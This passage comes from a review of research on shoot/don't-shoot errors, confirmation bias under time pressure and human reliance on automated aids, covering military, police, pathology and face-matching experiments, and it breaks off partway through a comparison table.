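A short training course does not seem to replace experience. In the 2013 study, 43 soldiers took a set of threat detection tests twice, and 22 of them worked through a computer training programme in between. Both groups improved, and the researchers detected no difference between them. They attributed this partly to practice on the tests and partly to a sample too small to reveal a modest benefit.

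### A high share of enemies

The psychologist William Helton's group at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand studied people who often have to fire and seldom have to hold back. The idea came from a dull computer task in which people are supposed to respond to every digit except 3, but get into a rhythm and respond to many of the 3s too. In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015) asked whether the same thing happens with a gun and real people.

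In the first experiment, seven students with little or no experience of firearms walked through part of a building with an infrared gun. They met nine research assistants on each of four circuits. Assistants wearing hats were foes and the rest were friends. Every assistant aimed at the student and fired after about a second, so students who hesitated were fired at. In the second experiment, 13 students stood in a hallway and watched a doorway. Every four seconds a masked assistant stepped into it for about a second and a half, wearing a cap forwards if a friend and backwards if a foe. The same students also did the digit task, using the same trigger to respond.

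| Task | Share of foes | Friends shot | Foes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 7 students | 11% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Rooms, 7 students | 50% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Rooms, 7 students | 89% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Doorway, 13 students | 11% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Doorway, 13 students | 89% | 32.7% | 0.6% |
| Digits, same 13 students | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Digits, same 13 students | 89% | 55.4% | 0.4% |

(For the digits, "friends shot" means responses to a digit that called for none.)

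When foes were common, the students shot a much larger share of the friends they met. The 23.5% figure is uncertain because each student met only four friends in that condition, so it represents about seven wrong shots in all. The doorway experiment provides stronger evidence, with about 20 friends per student and a difference too large to be due to chance. In the rooms, raising the share of foes from 11% to 50% made little difference, which led Wilson and colleagues to suggest that the increase in wrong shots begins somewhere between 50% and 89%.

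In the doorway task, students who fired faster also shot more friends. The correlation between response time and wrong shots was −0.64, though with 13 people the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.9. Students also fired about 0.14 seconds sooner when foes were common. The pace of the task may matter too. Digits appeared every 1.15 seconds and drew more wrong responses than the doorway figures, which appeared every four seconds. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, and neither experiment varied the pace of a single task.

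Wilson and colleagues conclude that repeated firing builds up a movement that people can't stop in time. An older explanation, that people's minds wander, fits less well because the students in the rooms reported being most focused when foes were most common. A lowered criterion for firing is harder to rule out. The averages from the doorway give a d′ of about 4.5 and a criterion of 0 when foes were rare, and about 3.0 and −1.0 when they were common. With eight foes to every friend, and if both errors are equally bad, the best criterion for a d′ of 3.0 is about −0.7, so most of the shift towards firing was what a sensible observer would do.

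The fall in d′ suggests that more than the criterion changed, but it depends on about a dozen missed foes out of some 2,080. Wilson and colleagues suspect that students sometimes missed a foe because they were resting for a moment. If so, those misses are not evidence of how well the students could tell a foe from a friend, and a change of criterion could explain all of the wrong shots. The switch in the gun recorded only trigger pulls, so it could not show whether a student who shot a friend already knew it was a friend.

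### The ability to hold fire

If failed stops cause mistaken shootings, people who are generally bad at stopping should shoot more of the wrong people. The lowered-criterion explanation does not predict this. The psychologist Adam Biggs and his colleagues have tested the prediction by measuring *inhibitory control*, the ability to hold back a response one is primed to make.

In the first of these studies, *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (2015), volunteers played four rounds of a shooting video game and then did four computer tasks that measured attention and inhibition. Those with poor inhibitory control shot more civilians. So did those who described themselves as easily distracted, but not those who described themselves as physically impulsive. This complicates the New Zealand account, because if the problem were failing to stop the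 trigger finger, physically impulsive people should have the most trouble. The tasks may partly measure how well people keep their minds on whether to fire at all.

The researchers then trained some of the volunteers to hold back responses, in three one-hour sessions, and trained others in visual search. The Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training* reports that volunteers trained to hold back responses tended to shoot fewer civilians afterwards, while those trained in visual search did not change. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation is. In Neuroscience News' *Avoiding Civilian Casualties With Help of Brain Training*, Biggs says that the trained group did not just shoot less, and so rejects the explanation that the training only made people more reluctant to fire (a higher criterion).

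Biggs and Pettijohn (2022), in *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, used realistic weapons and existing military training scenarios. Their participants were 62 active-duty Navy personnel, according to Tactical Science's *Shooting the Wrong Person*. Participants also completed five computer tasks, one of which measured how quickly they could cancel a response already under way. From the five tasks, the researchers derived separate scores for stopping ability, response speed and three aspects of how people dealt with colours and emotional faces.

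People with better stopping ability caused fewer unintended casualties, even after controlling for marksmanship and the number of shots fired. Controlling for shots fired matters because someone who fires at everything will hit more bystanders. A person one standard deviation better at stopping shot about 0.3 standard deviations fewer of the wrong people (standardised coefficient −0.295). If stopping ability is unrelated to the other predictors, it accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in unintended casualties between people.

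Response speed predicted how many lethal rounds people landed on real threats. Tactical Science concludes that getting faster does not necessarily make people more likely to shoot the wrong person, which seems to contradict the doorway experiment. Both results can be true, because a person may be fast by processing what they see quickly or by settling for less evidence, and only the latter should reduce accuracy. The statistical method also exaggerates the separation between speed and accuracy, since its standard form produces uncorrelated scores.

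### Matching the errors to their causes

In these experiments, short views mainly produced misses. A lower criterion for responding cannot explain this on its own, because it would have led the cadets to shoot more of the enemies and the soldiers to mark more of the threats. A better explanation is that short views gave them too little evidence and too little time to aim or click. A high share of enemies led to wrong shots and almost no misses, which suggests a lower criterion, failures to stop a shot, or both. The studies by Biggs and colleagues make it likely that such failures contribute, but they compared different people, not different deadlines, so they do not show that haste makes stopping harder.

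Weak evidence and a lower criterion for firing can also occur together. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel decided whether to shoot at targets that were clear or unclear. With unclear targets they were worse at telling friend from foe and more inclined to fire, so they hit more enemies but also engaged more friends. Unclear targets are not the same as limited time, but a gunner who only glimpses a target has much the same problem. If haste has the same effect, a crew would lose sensitivity and fire more readily, which would endanger bystanders.

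Some research on police shootings comes closer to testing the effect of deadlines. People see a man holding either a gun or a harmless object and must press "shoot" or "don't shoot". *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* summarises a pattern in undergraduates and members of the public. With 0.85 seconds to respond, they tended to be slower to press "don't shoot" when an unarmed man was Black than when he was white. With 0.63 seconds, they were more likely to shoot an unarmed man if he was Black. The extra fifth of a second seems to have let people overcome a mistaken first impression, which suggests that under the shorter deadline they acted before they had enough evidence.

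### From the simulator to a street

The students in New Zealand were not soldiers. In an earlier account of the doorway experiment, *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (2013), Wilson, Head and Helton concede that mistakes in the task had none of the consequences they would have on a battlefield, such as a death or a court martial. Real soldiers might be more careful because they fear making a terrible mistake, or less careful because they fear for their own lives. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues point out in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* that many studies of cognitive training have the same weakness, because they used untrained people, simulated weapons or both.

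Training may lower the error rates considerably. In *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, second-year police cadets scored close to perfect in video scenarios, even before any special instruction. This may mean that trained people rarely make such errors, or only that the scenarios were easy. Either way, one third is a poor estimate of how often professionals would shoot friends.

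Enemies were also much more common in the experiments than on the invented street, where only 0.5% of people were armed. One figure in six was an enemy in Burke's simulator, and one in nine in the New Zealand experiments when enemies were rarest. A street resembles the condition with 89% foes only in the middle of a firefight, when most civilians have fled and most of the people left are enemies. Bystanders are also at risk on a quiet street, because so many of them are present that even a low error rate endangers several. A crew that fired at 1.2% of unarmed people, the rate at the doorway when foes were rare, would fire at about 12 of the 995 unarmed people on the invented street while looking for 5 armed ones.

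The tasks also left out most of what a soldier can do. Biggs (2022) warns in *Applying inhibitory control theories to shoot/don't-shoot decisions* that a task in which people either respond or hold back builds in assumptions about the use of force. The New Zealand students could not shout a warning, take cover or keep watching, and they had their guns raised and were under instruction to fire quickly. In a vehicle, the commander has to give an order and the gunner is supposed to confirm the target before firing, so one person's reflex should seldom decide whether to fire. Once the order is given, though, the gunner is in much the same position as the students, primed to fire and with perhaps a second to notice that the man in the sight is a friend.

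## Experiments on whether haste strengthens confirmation bias

Many writers believe that haste makes people cling to their first belief. The accumulation model implies that a belief can gain influence simply because hurried people take in less new evidence, whereas confirmation bias in the strict sense would mean that they treat that evidence less fairly. Researchers can separate these effects by giving hurried and unhurried people evidence that either supports or contradicts what they believe. People who take in less should respond less to both kinds of evidence, while people who have become more biased should resist only the contradicting kind.

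### Detectives, jurors and software testers

In the best-known experiment, the Swedish psychologists Karl Ask and Pär Granhag gave criminal investigators the early findings of a homicide case and asked how likely it was that the prime suspect was guilty. The investigators then read a witness statement that either supported or contradicted the suspect's guilt, and judged the case again. Those with enough time adjusted their view to fit the statement, while those under time pressure kept their first view whichever statement they had read.

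The hurried investigators did cling to their first belief, but apparently because they made little use of either statement. This looks more like taking in less evidence than like treating it unfairly. The evidence for this isn't conclusive, because a supporting statement may have had little room to strengthen an already strong belief. The groups were also small, with 49 investigators in total and about a dozen for each combination of statement and time pressure.

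The investigators in the experiment did treat evidence unfairly. Ask (2006) reports in his doctoral thesis that they rated the contradicting version of the witness's statement as less reliable, although the witness's background and viewing conditions were the same in both versions. But he reports this for the investigators as a whole, so it is not evidence that haste made them less fair.

In an earlier experiment that did not vary time pressure, Ask and Granhag gave 50 investigators and 68 students one of two starting hypotheses about a homicide, followed by the same evidence. The students interpreted the evidence in line with their hypothesis, but the investigators found it incriminating whichever hypothesis they had started from, which suggests a general readiness to see guilt. A soldier with the same tendency would be inclined to see threats regardless of what the briefing had led them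 to expect.

Anger may also stop people from using late evidence. In another experiment in the thesis, 61 experienced police officers recalled an event at work that had made them either angry or sad, and then read about an assault. The sad officers rated the suspect's guilt 7.4 on a nine-point scale after a supporting witness statement and 5.4 after a contradicting one. The angry officers' ratings were 6.7 and 6.2, although they were under no time pressure. The experiment had no group in a neutral mood, so Ask could not tell whether anger had made officers less attentive to the statement or sadness had made them more attentive.

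Haste could also make people more likely to keep their first belief by stopping them from thinking of alternatives. Kim, Alison and Christiansen (2020) note in *The impact of individual differences on investigative hypothesis generation under time pressure* that people tend to think of fewer explanations when they are short of time. For example, a crew member who has thought only of an ambush will not look for signs that a car has broken down.

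The other study that writers often cite was mainly about typefaces. The psychologists Ivan Hernandez and Jesse Preston biased people for or against the defendant in a mock trial before showing them the evidence. According to *Difficult-to-read font reduces political polarity, study finds* (2012), people acted on this bias less when the evidence was in a hard-to-read font. The idea was that difficult text makes people think more carefully. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) cite the study for a different result, that working under a clock timer markedly increased people's confirmation bias.

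That result fits the claim about haste, but later evidence has weakened the theory behind the experiment. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues combined data from 16 experiments and found no evidence that hard-to-read fonts improve performance on reasoning tests. Reasoning tests don't measure confirmation bias, so this finding does not refute Hernandez and Preston, but it makes it less certain that the timer worked by preventing careful thought.

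Software testers can check that a program does what it should, or they can try to make it fail. People tend to prefer the first kind of test, which can only confirm that the program works as expected. Salman and colleagues found that time pressure did not significantly strengthen this preference, as Rosbach and colleagues also report. This result does not prove that haste has no effect, especially if testers already run mostly confirming tests when they have plenty of time.

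The tasks also differed, which may explain the conflicting results. Salman's testers had to decide what evidence to look for, while the investigators and mock jurors were given evidence and only had to judge it. A vehicle crew has to do both, choosing whether to look again at a suspicious window or at the rest of the street and then judging what it sees.

### Pathologists with advice from a machine

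Rosbach and colleagues studied confirmation bias, haste and machine advice together. Their 28 participants worked routinely with tissue samples, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Of the 28, 25 were qualified pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of cells in tissue images that were tumour cells. Errors in this task can harm patients, because a laboratory that overestimates the percentage may trust a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour for the test to work.

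The experts first judged 20 images alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an estimate from AI software on the screen. The software was a real system that was very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but the experts could still answer after the countdown ended.

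Suppose the correct figure is 30%. An expert working alone estimates 45%, sees an AI estimate of 50%, and then answers 49%. The expert may simply have followed the AI, or may have accepted its advice because it seemed to confirm the earlier estimate. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared advice close to the expert's own estimate with advice far from it. Someone who simply follows the AI should give both the same weight, while someone with confirmation bias should give more weight to the close advice.

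The first analysis used cases in which the expert's unaided estimate, the AI's estimate and the final answer all erred in the same direction, and the final answer was wrong by more than five percentage points. For every additional 10 points between the expert's unaided estimate and the AI's, the final answer was about 6 points further from the AI's (a slope of 0.61). This alone does not establish confirmation bias because, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, an expert who always moved a fixed share of the way towards the advice would produce the same pattern.

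They therefore estimated how much weight the experts gave to their own earlier estimate and to the AI's. When the two estimates were within 15 points of each other, the experts gave a weight of 0.25 to their own and 0.60 to the AI's. When the estimates were further apart, they gave 0.47 to their own and 0.43 to the AI's. The experts were also more confident when the estimates were close, at 3.9 on a five-point scale compared with 3.2.

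This is evidence that people give more weight to a machine's advice when it agrees with their own judgment, but the close and distant cases differed in more than distance. The researchers restricted the close cases to those in which the AI was wrong in the same direction as the expert, and did not restrict the distant cases in this way. Discounting distant advice can also be sensible, especially when it comes from software that makes large mistakes. If an expert's estimate is 40% and the machine's is 80%, at least one of them is far off, and it may well be the machine's.

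To test the effect of haste, Rosbach and colleagues repeated only the first analysis. The slope was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. They conclude that haste seemed to weaken confirmation bias, and suggest that automation bias may have replaced it. But the slope also falls if experts simply move further towards all advice, as these invented experts show.

| Invented expert | Distance left when advice is 10 points away | Distance left when advice is 30 points away | Slope |
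|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 40% of the way to all advice | 6 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Moves 50% of the way to all advice | 5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Moves 60% towards close advice, 40% towards distant advice | 4 | 18 | 0.7 |
| Moves 70% towards close advice, 50% towards distant advice | 3 | 15 | 0.6 |

The experts in the top two rows don't favour close advice, and those in the bottom two favour it to the same degree as each other. In each pair, moving 10 percentage points further towards all advice lowers the slope by 0.1. The real experts' slope fell by 0.09, so this may reflect only greater dependence on the AI. The researchers did not repeat the analysis of weights for hurried and unhurried cases, and they report no test of whether the two slopes differ by more than chance. The effect of haste on the experts' confirmation bias is therefore unknown, though there is no sign that it increased the bias.

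There is better evidence that haste increased dependence on the machine. The researchers scored each answer as

dependence = distance moved from own estimate / (distance moved from own estimate + distance left to the advice)

so that 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). Confidence hardly changed (3.65 and 3.63), so the experts don't seem to have turned to the machine because they felt less sure of their answers.

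Some of this rise could be an artefact of the score, which counts any change of answer as dependence on the AI. Suppose an expert says 40% alone, the AI says 60%, and the expert ignores it but says 30% the second time. The score is 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, even though the expert moved away from the advice. If haste made the experts' estimates more erratic, the score would rise without any increase in dependence. If the rise is real, it is a fault only where the AI was less accurate than a hurried pathologist working alone.

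### Soldiers revising a threat assessment

A US Army Research Institute study, *The Influence of Expertise and Decision Environment on Collective Hypothesis Generation*, more closely resembled the work of a patrol. Leins, Leonard and colleagues (2018) tested 115 soldiers in 30 groups of three or four. Each group looked at a picture, such as a village road, and agreed on a threat rating from 1 to 5. Up to four new details then appeared, one every six seconds, and a red arrow pointed to each for a second. One detail was important, as disturbed earth on a road would be because it could indicate a buried bomb. It always appeared second or third, and the other details mattered little. Soldiers pulled a trigger to stop the sequence when a detail changed their assessment.

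Half of the scenarios showed military scenes, and the other half showed patients arriving at a hospital, a setting meant to be unfamiliar. For half of the scenarios, the researchers told the groups that they had two minutes for ten scenarios and showed them a countdown. This allowed 12 seconds per scenario, enough time to see about two details, so a group that took the limit seriously would often have had to stop before the important detail appeared.

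Time pressure did not make the groups reassess sooner. Leins and colleagues counted a reassessment as on time if it came when the important detail appeared, early if it came before, and late if it came after a further detail.

| Groups | Early | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced, unhurried | 13% | 38% | 50% |
| Less experienced, hurried | 13% | 27% | 61% |
| More experienced, unhurried | 28% | 44% | 28% |
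| More experienced, hurried | 38% | 31% | 31% |

The researchers were surprised that the hurried, less experienced groups were usually late. However, these groups were late half of the time even without a time limit. The reported tests show that they were mostly late when hurried, but not that haste made them late more often. Experience helped only in the familiar military scenarios, where the more experienced groups were on time in 53% of cases and the less experienced groups in 30%. In the medical scenarios, the figures were 25% and 34%.

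The ratings are more informative than the timing of a reassessment, since a group may reassess late because it is clinging to its first view or only because it wants to see more. Groups raised their ratings by 0.77 points on average, and time pressure made no reliable difference to this change. If haste made soldiers hold on to their first assessment, the change should have been smaller under time pressure. But the experiment did not test whether haste makes soldiers cling to a belief that a place is dangerous, which is the kind of clinging that endangers civilians. No group had to give up such a belief, because every picture started out fairly neutral and the details either pointed to danger or meant little.

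The time pressure was also weak. The countdown paused while the soldiers typed and whenever someone pulled the trigger, so they could discuss a scene without using up time. In an earlier experiment by Leins and colleagues with the same pictures, soldiers working alone stopped sooner under time pressure, after seeing fewer details. Groups in that research again waited before deciding. A gunner with seconds to decide is more like the soldiers working alone, because talking with the crew would use up that time.

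### Countermeasures in command teams

Singapore's armed forces began studying remedies for confirmation bias after reviewing research that might improve command teams' work. In *Countering Positive Confirmation Biases in Command Teams*, Chia (2005) blames the bias for disasters such as the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The paper describes an experiment with 48 officers, most of them majors, in teams of four. In the scenario, they took command of an armoured brigade whose commander had just died. A map of 64 squares showed some enemy tanks, and the briefing encouraged the officers to believe that there were no others. They had one drone flight left and could photograph ten squares before deciding whether to attack or withdraw.

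Each officer made a plan, and then the team agreed on one. A plan scored +10 if all the photographs were of the tanks already on the map and −10 if all were of places where undetected tanks might be. The 144 individual plans averaged 3.8, and more than 40 of them scored close to +10. Chia takes any score above zero as evidence of confirmation bias.

To study stress, Chia varied how close the enemy tanks were. The average score was above 6 when they were near, meaning that officers used about 80% of their photographs on known tanks, and just above 2 when they were far away, meaning about 60%. Chia concludes that stress makes confirmation bias worse, but did not set a deadline or measure stress. Officers also had good reason to watch nearby tanks more closely, since those can attack sooner, so the higher score may reflect sound priorities rather than greater bias.

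The experiment compared two displays intended to reduce the bias during the team discussion. One combined the four plans into a single map, and the other showed where the plans overlapped and differed. An officer on the course had suggested showing the differences, after teams without a display had talked without making progress or deferred to a dominant member. Without a display, a team's final score was close to the midpoint between its members' highest and lowest scores. The combined map moved teams towards looking for undetected tanks. The overlap map did the same when the known tanks were near, but had the opposite effect when they were far.

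Chia considers the overlap map the more precise remedy, assuming that 70% of the photographs should go to known tanks. On the experiment's own measure, however, the map increased confirmation bias when the tanks were far away. All the shifts were small, no more than about 1.5 points on a 20-point scale. Chia also accepted a 25% risk of a false positive, rather than the usual 5%, so the displays are at most promising ideas.

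It can also be hard to plant a false expectation in experienced officers. In *From the Knowledge of Understanding to Military Deception*, Buis (2008) had officers at a US Army school study a real battle and then watch a simulation that began the same way but ended differently. Their forecasts of whether the attack would succeed did not differ significantly from those of officers who had not studied the battle.

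### From minutes to seconds

Some forms of confirmation bias take time, so they are more likely to affect a crew while it is watching and waiting. A detective reading a witness statement can think of reasons to distrust the witness, and a staff officer can choose where to send a drone, but a gunner with a three-second view can do little of either. If a crew has watched a parked van for ten minutes in the belief that it contains a bomb, the commander may have explained away the driver's toolbox before the driver steps out. Evidence from investigators and command teams applies best to this waiting period. A display like Chia's would also be most useful then, because four people cannot compare maps in three seconds.

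People can take in too little evidence on any timescale. The accumulation model predicts that a prior expectation influences a gunner much more when he is hurried. The research on police shootings is consistent with this for decisions made in under a second, because the shorter deadline turned a racial difference in response times into a difference in wrong shots. Ask and Granhag's investigators, who had far longer, also stayed closer to their first belief when hurried.

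A hurried gunner will therefore probably make more errors that agree with the briefing, even though there is little evidence that haste makes people judge evidence less fairly. None of these experiments tested this directly by giving crews either a true or a false briefing and then either a long or a short look at armed and unarmed people.

Automated target cues complicate the prediction. The pathologists had made their own estimates at least two weeks before they saw the AI's, whereas a gunner's screen may mark a man as soon as he appears. If haste then makes the gunner hold on to his first idea, that idea will often have come from the cue.

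## Laboratory experiments on time pressure and automated aids

Researchers often treat it as settled that hurried people depend more on machines. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of people who write software with AI tools, calls the evidence "robust" and uses it to validate a new measure of dependence. Participants had either one hour or four hours to build a web application, and the researchers reasoned that a valid measure should score the one-hour group higher. Higher scores in that group can't also serve as independent evidence that haste increases dependence, because any other result would have counted against the measure.

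The experiments had mixed results. In some, people under time pressure followed the aid more, while in others time pressure hurt performance as much with an aid as without one. The results differ partly because researchers have measured dependence in different ways, by how often people consult the aid, how often they change an answer to match it, how much they search for themselves, and how accurate they are with its help. These measures can diverge, since a hurried person may follow the aid more and become more accurate by doing so. To detect automation bias, researchers must also look separately at the cases in which the aid was wrong, and not every experiment reports this.

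### Experiments that found more dependence

The claim draws heavily on work by the psychologist Stephen Rice and his colleagues. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance suffered under time pressure when the aid was unreliable.

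The harm with the unreliable aid suggests that people were saving effort rather than judging which aid to trust. But haste probably also made their own judgements less accurate, which could explain some of the harm.

Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe earlier work in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, people complied with the aid and did at least as well as it did. In a follow-up experiment, Tunstall and Rice varied both the time pressure and how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, presumably because people could find those without help.

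Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could be used to make people less likely to ignore good automation. This could only work with an aid whose signals are usually right. On the invented street, where 8% of flags are correct, a crew that complied more readily would mostly be accepting false alarms.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 American adults judged online whether two photographs showed the same person. They saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, they gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and participants were told this in the instructions.

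Participants switched between "same" and "different" in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view. The system's answer raised their accuracy by about 15 percentage points after the short view and 12 after the long one. Hua and colleagues point out that hurried people had more opportunities to switch because more of their first answers were wrong. The reported averages imply that first answers were wrong 37% of the time after 2 seconds and 32% after 10, which gives 0.48 switches per initial error after the short view and 0.46 after the long one. Haste seems to have left more errors for the system to correct without making people much more willing to accept its corrections.

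An experiment on planning missile strikes has a similar weakness. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), match missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or use software that proposed matches. They had five minutes in the calm version. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving a minute and a half to plan again.

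The odds of calling on the software doubled in the hurried version (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). Neither performance nor the most common sequences of actions people used to build a plan differed significantly between the versions. However, the hurried version also required a second plan, so someone who called on the software once per plan would call twice as often regardless of time pressure. The researchers found similar numbers of calls in the two versions during the first three and a half minutes, but this doesn't rule out an effect of having to plan twice.

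Some participants said afterwards that they should have used the software when the new orders came, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Time pressure can therefore also reduce dependence on an aid when people have to remember to ask for its help. This does not apply to a mark that appears automatically in a gunner's sight. Other participants refused to use the software because they knew that its plans were usually not the best possible. The participant with the best score in the hurried version accepted the software's plan as good enough and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles.

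### Experiments that found no added dependence

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Some had 5 seconds per bag and the others had 10. Everyone searched half of the bags alone and half with an aid that was right 85% of the time. A red or green circle first showed the aid's result for the whole bag. Participants then saw the full image for a fifth of a second and then had to uncover it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse.

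Accuracy was 90.4% among people given 10 seconds and 83.7% among those given 5. The 5-second group missed more of the weapons (by 9.4 percentage points) and raised false alarms on more of the harmless bags (by 4.0 points). Time pressure reduced performance about as much with the aid as without it, and Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that hurried people relied on the aid more.

Some of the added misses may come from the scoring. Running out of time counted as a "safe" answer, which was a miss if the bag held a weapon and correct if it didn't. Slow answers in the 5-second group would therefore look like reluctance to report threats, and that group did appear to have a stricter criterion for reporting them.

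The aid made participants slightly less accurate (86.3%, compared with 88.3% without it). In each block of 60 bags, half of which held a weapon, it gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon. Judging from the averages, participants found about 90% of the weapons with or without the aid. But they wrongly reported weapons in 17% of the harmless bags with it and 13% without it. The aid's false alarms evidently misled them sometimes, although the researchers did not analyse those bags separately. Participants can't have always followed the aid, because it wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless bags, more than they did.

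With the aid, participants also searched less of a harmless bag before calling it safe, so they depended on the aid to some extent whether or not they were in a hurry.

Haste did increase the influence of another expectation in this experiment, about where the weapon would be. The researchers put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, participants were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was there than when it was elsewhere, and with 10 seconds the location made no difference. This resembles the accumulation model's prediction that a prior expectation matters more under haste. But hurried people most likely just searched the usual place first and ran out of time for the rest.

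In two earlier experiments with luggage images, Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds per image and had them work alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. Time pressure impaired performance both with and without an aid when the advice came before people inspected the image, but only without an aid when the advice came afterwards. It did not improve overall performance in either experiment, even with the highly reliable aid, which conflicts with Rice's findings.

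Rieger and Manzey got a result closer to Rice's with a different task. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, they asked people to find target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure reduced the sensitivity of people working alone, but not of people with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched less under time pressure and also when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed it without checking thoroughly. Even so, people using the aid were less sensitive than the aid alone, with or without time pressure, so they must sometimes have overruled it when it was right.

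### What people did with wrong advice

The best evidence that haste makes people follow bad advice comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). Online participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. For each alien, one medicine was best, one was second-best but still worked, and the rest were wrong. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. Hurried participants saw one countdown for the whole session and another suggesting a limit of 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed.

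In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without the countdowns. When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, unhurried people followed 41% of the wrong or second-best recommendations and hurried people followed 59%. When the advice came after people had given their own answer, the figures were 36% and 44%, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, about half of these flawed recommendations were for a medicine that worked, and someone with little time may reasonably settle for one. Following them also did little harm overall. When the advice came first, time pressure lowered the average score from 0.77 to 0.74, on a scale that gave half a point for the second-best medicine. Without any advice, it lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.51. Hurried participants followed more bad advice, but they still scored much higher with advice than without it.

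An earlier experiment with 159 people found a much smaller effect. The same people worked with and without countdowns in alternating five-minute blocks. When the advice came first, they followed 56% of the flawed recommendations with countdowns and 51% without (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with countdowns kept working quickly after the countdowns stopped. Such carryover would hide some of the effect of time pressure in any experiment that tests the same people under both conditions. It can't explain the null result of the 2021 luggage study, which put different people in the hurried and unhurried groups.

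In the face-matching experiment, the system erred on only two pairs in each block, so participants had few chances to resist wrong advice. On those pairs, seeing the system's answer reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its initial level after a 2-second view and by 31% after a 10-second view. The effect of viewing time was not statistically significant, but two errors per block are too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

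Participants' confidence made a clearer difference to how often they switched to the system's answer. Those who said they were guessing switched in 30% of trials when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been sure of their first answer switched in about 7% of trials in both cases. Participants used their own doubt to decide when to follow the system, which did little to help them distinguish good advice from bad.

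In a 2026 analysis of the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert judged an image correctly alone but went wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. An estimate counted as correct if it put the percentage of tumour cells on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. The experts gave up a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases with the ten-second countdown and in 19 of 280 without it, about 7% in each condition.

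The experts' final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. But the errors varied so widely that, with 19 cases in each condition, a gap this large could easily be due to chance. The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the rate must have been higher among cases in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

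The experts gave the AI's estimates more weight under the countdown. In a model that predicted each final answer from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's, the weight on the AI's was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. This greater dependence did not lead the experts to cross the 25% line wrongly more often. Over the whole experiment, the AI led them to correct 29 wrong judgements and to change 38 right ones to wrong, although it reduced their average error.

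The five experiments with the fullest reports differ in almost every respect:

| Task | Participants | Time when hurried and unhurried | Aid's accuracy | When the advice came | Wrong advice analysed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 129 adults online | 2 or 10 seconds to look (5 in a middle condition) | 92.3% | After own answer | Yes, two cases per block |
| Missile planning | 16, mostly from MIT | 1.5 minutes to re-plan, or 5 minutes for one plan | Plans always valid, usually not the best | On request | No |
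| Luggage, 2021 | 45 novices | 5 or 10 seconds per bag | 85% | Before looking | No |
| Alien medicines, main experiment | 316 adults online | 20 minutes with or without countdowns | Best medicine 60%, second-best 20% | With the puzzle or after own answer | Yes, together with second-best advice |
| Tumour cells | 28 pathology experts | 10-second countdown or none | Very accurate on about half of the images | With the image, at least two weeks after own estimate | Yes |

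### Task difficulty and the quality of the aid

Much of the disagreement makes sense once one compares how accurate people were alone with how accurate the aid was. The rule for justified dependence says that following an aid pays when it is more accurate than the person would be in the time available. Three of the experiments allow the comparison:

| Task | Alone, hurried | Alone, unhurried | Aid alone | With aid, hurried | With aid, unhurried |
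|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 63% | 68% | 92% | 78% | 80% |
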